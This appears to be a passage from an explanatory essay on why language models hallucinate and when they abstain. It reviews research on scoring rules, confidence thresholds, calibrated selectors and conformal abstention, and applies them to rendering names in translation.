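The proof starts from the fact that producing valid answers is harder than recognising them. If a model produced only true birthdays, anyone could use its probabilities to tell true claims about birthdays from false ones. Nobody can do this better than chance for birthdays missing from the training text, so the model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a minimum error rate remains even if the training text contains no mistakes and includes examples of "I don't know".

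The theorem is about facts, but its distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts also applies to names. Pinyin is a pattern that a model can learn from some names and apply to others it hasn't seen. The birthplace of a private person called Zhang Wei is arbitrary, and may appear only in a single obituary. A foreign title such as *Il giovane Holden* is also arbitrary, but it appears often because the novel is famous. The Italian title of a minor novel may appear once or never.

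The floor doesn't explain every invented name. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

The floor also does not apply to finished chatbots. A base model must make these errors only because it is calibrated to its training text, and later training can teach it to decline instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

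### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The later training often fails to teach this, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Accuracy tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. M-ETA has the same flaw because it scores a flagged name the same as a wrong one.

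On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When GPT-5 mini was told to make its best guess, it became the more accurate of the two.

They also tested how accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results for four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

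| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 right ones. Most users would accept that trade, but a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it, because the check lowered the accuracy of all four models.

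The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, then answering with confidence p has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points per error, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.) This is the expected-cost rule in another form. An error scores four points below a right answer and an abstention scores one point below, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

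Stating the penalty matters because the right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold and the points for each outcome in every question, as some school exams do in their instructions. A model that does well at every threshold can then guess in a pub quiz but abstain when it is unsure about a medical record.

Stating the rule helped the four models only partly. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all of them still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

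### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The experiments on this all use questions with short factual answers, and none tests how models render names. PopQA is the most relevant set because its questions are about named people, places and works, many of them obscure. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions, some of which have names as answers.

Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes whether a model abstains from whether it abstains more when the stakes are higher, a difference that a simple count of abstentions misses. The study covers 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. Moon asked them 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, under the stated rule at several thresholds, and tested the wording on 500 of these questions.

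At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate to 91%. But with that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

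Some decisions were inconsistent whatever the models' real confidence was. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should not answer it at 90%. On average, decisions on 13.5% of the questions broke this rule, and for one version the figure was 40%.

Moon then tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. If the probability was 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold was 50% and withhold it when the threshold was 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it perfectly. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.31 and 0.46, but they barely adjusted their abstentions when answering questions themselves.

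Training was of limited help. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide whether to answer according to the stated threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, an untrained threshold at which it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction made it answer almost all of them.

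These are small models, and the four larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. The best models of late 2026 may respond better. But a translation company can't assume that a model told to "use an established equivalent only if you are 95% sure" will apply a 95% threshold. The instruction may make the model more cautious in general, or change nothing.

### Prompts with stated payoffs

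*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve decisions about when to answer by changing only the prompt. The prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer, states the points for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when p is above 70%.

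As in the test for the Refusal Index, the researchers then made the model answer the questions it had declined. On PopQA, the results were:

| Model | Coverage, plain question | Selective risk, plain question | Coverage, I-CALM | Selective risk, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% |

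GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right, which is much better than abstaining at random. The prompt also reduced errors more for obscure subjects than for popular ones, so it may help with unfamiliar names.

But under the announced scoring, a model should have answered only when it had a better than 70% chance of being right, and all three models' answers were right less often than that. In a separate test, the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which meant GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% confident. Its selective risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a much larger effect, but the model still sometimes answered, even though abstaining would have earned far more than a right answer.

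When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama only 0.2%, which is severe over-abstention. Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with keeping the same number of answers, chosen by the model's highest stated confidence. They report that I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better on average, but most of this gain comes from Llama, and for GPT-5 mini choosing by confidence worked slightly better.

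### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow the threshold, a developer can have a separate program apply it. The model always produces a candidate answer, and the program releases it only if its estimated probability of being right is above the threshold. The quality of the result then depends on the estimate.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared three sources for the estimate, using Qwen3-14B. The cheapest asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the raw scores it gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. If z is the difference between the two scores, the estimated probability is

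1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A calibrated version replaces z with αz + β. The researchers chose α and β to fit the model's record on 500 other questions. The third source is a selector, a copy of the model with a small number of retrained weights. Trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 questions, it predicts whether an answer is correct.

They tested all three on the same candidate answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%:

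| Estimate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement, uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Model's own judgement, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The uncorrected estimates were far too high, so the program released too many wrong answers. Calibration fixed much of this but could not change how the answers ranked. At the 85% threshold, the calibrated estimate released only two of 2,000 answers. The selector released about 21% at the same threshold, with an error rate of 11%, because it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

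The advantage only partly held on different material. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, the selector answered 9.5% and got 43% of those wrong. It did better than the calibrated estimate, but answering nothing would have been better under the scoring rule.

Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning, but twelve runs with four recipes produced no consistent gain. One difficulty is that the method compares several responses to the same question. If every response gives an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the model gets no signal that it should have abstained.

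A person reviewed 150 of their graded responses with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording was not on its list. The same problem could affect names. If the list contained only "Rachmaninov", a selector trained on those grades to predict whether an answer is right would learn to treat "Rachmaninoff" as wrong.

Moon's experiments also included an external threshold, where a program released only the answers whose estimated confidence was high enough. When the estimates were calibrated on the same kind of questions, a 50% threshold released 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. A 75% threshold released 17%, of which 82% were right, and a 90% threshold released 4%, of which 89% were right. When Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the program released too many answers, and at the 75% threshold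 it scored worse than never answering. Calibrating on PopQA made it too cautious on TriviaQA. A threshold that works for famous films could likewise be too lenient for obscure ones.

### Conformal abstention

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee on how often the released answers are right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, describe one that works with any score for uncertainty:

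1. Take n questions with known answers. Have the model answer them, then record each answer's uncertainty score and whether it is right.
2. Choose the share a of questions that the model should answer, and set the threshold so that about this share of the scores fall below it.
3. For a new question, release the answer only if its score is below the threshold.

The first guarantee is that the model answers a new question with a probability of at least a, and at most 1/(n + 1) more. The second concerns the released answers:

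P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ r / (a + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of right answers among the n, and r is a lower bound on the share of right answers that fall below the threshold. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions. If 450 of the 600 right answers fall below the threshold, r is about 0.75, and the bound is about 0.75 / 0.501 × 0.6, or 90%. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to correctness, about 300 of the right answers would fall below the threshold, and the bound would be no better than the model's overall accuracy of 60%.

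Xu and colleagues therefore worked largely on a better score, which combines the model's token probabilities with internal signals of whether stored knowledge shaped the answer. Across six sets of questions, the answers released with this score were right 75.0% of the time on average, more often than with any other score they tried. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved translation.

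The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that a new question is like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. This assumption fails if a translation service's documents change from sports reports to asylum files. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold for all names together while failing for the rare ones. A smaller problem is that the formula uses c/n, the model's accuracy on the n questions, as though it were the true accuracy, and the two could differ greatly when n is only a few dozen.

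### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives only a vague ranking for handling uncertainty, according to Kalai and colleagues. It ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with almost any confidence threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a penalty of 0.1 points per error makes answering worthwhile above 9% confidence, while a penalty of 99 points raises the threshold to 99%.

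In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, but this standard doesn't cover when to answer. Both companies also want their models to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

These principles aren't specific to names or translation. They clearly support asking an applicant how she spells her name, but they don't settle whether a model that is 70% sure of *Inverso* as the Italian title of *The Peripheral* should use it, keep the English title or print both. A business that uses a model for translation has to supply that rule itself, along with some idea of how much harm a wrong name would do.

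### A fixed default or a choice for each name

A business could give the model one fixed rule, such as "Transliterate every name and add the original script at first mention, unless the glossary has an established equivalent." This keeps each name consistent throughout a document and requires no estimate of confidence. An editor can also check whether the model followed the rule. Moon's results favour simple instructions like this, since a line about the form of the reply strongly affected the models' responses, while a number hardly affected them.

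The best objection to a single rule is that the stakes differ from case to case. If the glossary omitted Jackie Chan, the rule would turn him into Cheng Long in a film review, even though almost any model has learned his English name. On a passport form, the same rule would enter a spelling that is wrong for many applicants. Both errors are predictable, and a model that weighed the consequences would avoid them.

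Choosing case by case handles both examples well, but it depends on confidence estimates that are often too high. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence in the names it recalls for actors but is right only 85% of the time. With the costs used earlier, it will use those names at an expected cost of 3 each, whereas a crude rule of always transliterating would cost 1 each. The reader has no sign when a name is wrong.

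It is also hard to agree on how heavily to penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. With names, much of the harm may also fall on the person named, who is often not the user.

An agency can combine the two approaches by choosing once for each type of document instead of once for each name. It can have the model ask about every name on an official form but freely use recalled equivalents in film subtitles. Within one type of document, a program can allow exceptions when the model's confidence is above a threshold, provided that someone has calibrated that confidence on names from similar documents. In Moon's test with OLMo 3 7B at a 75% threshold, calibrating on 100 labelled questions left the program worse than never answering, 200 made it slightly better, and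 2,540 improved it only a little more. If names behave similarly, an agency might need to check only a few hundred renderings, but it would have to repeat the work when its documents changed.
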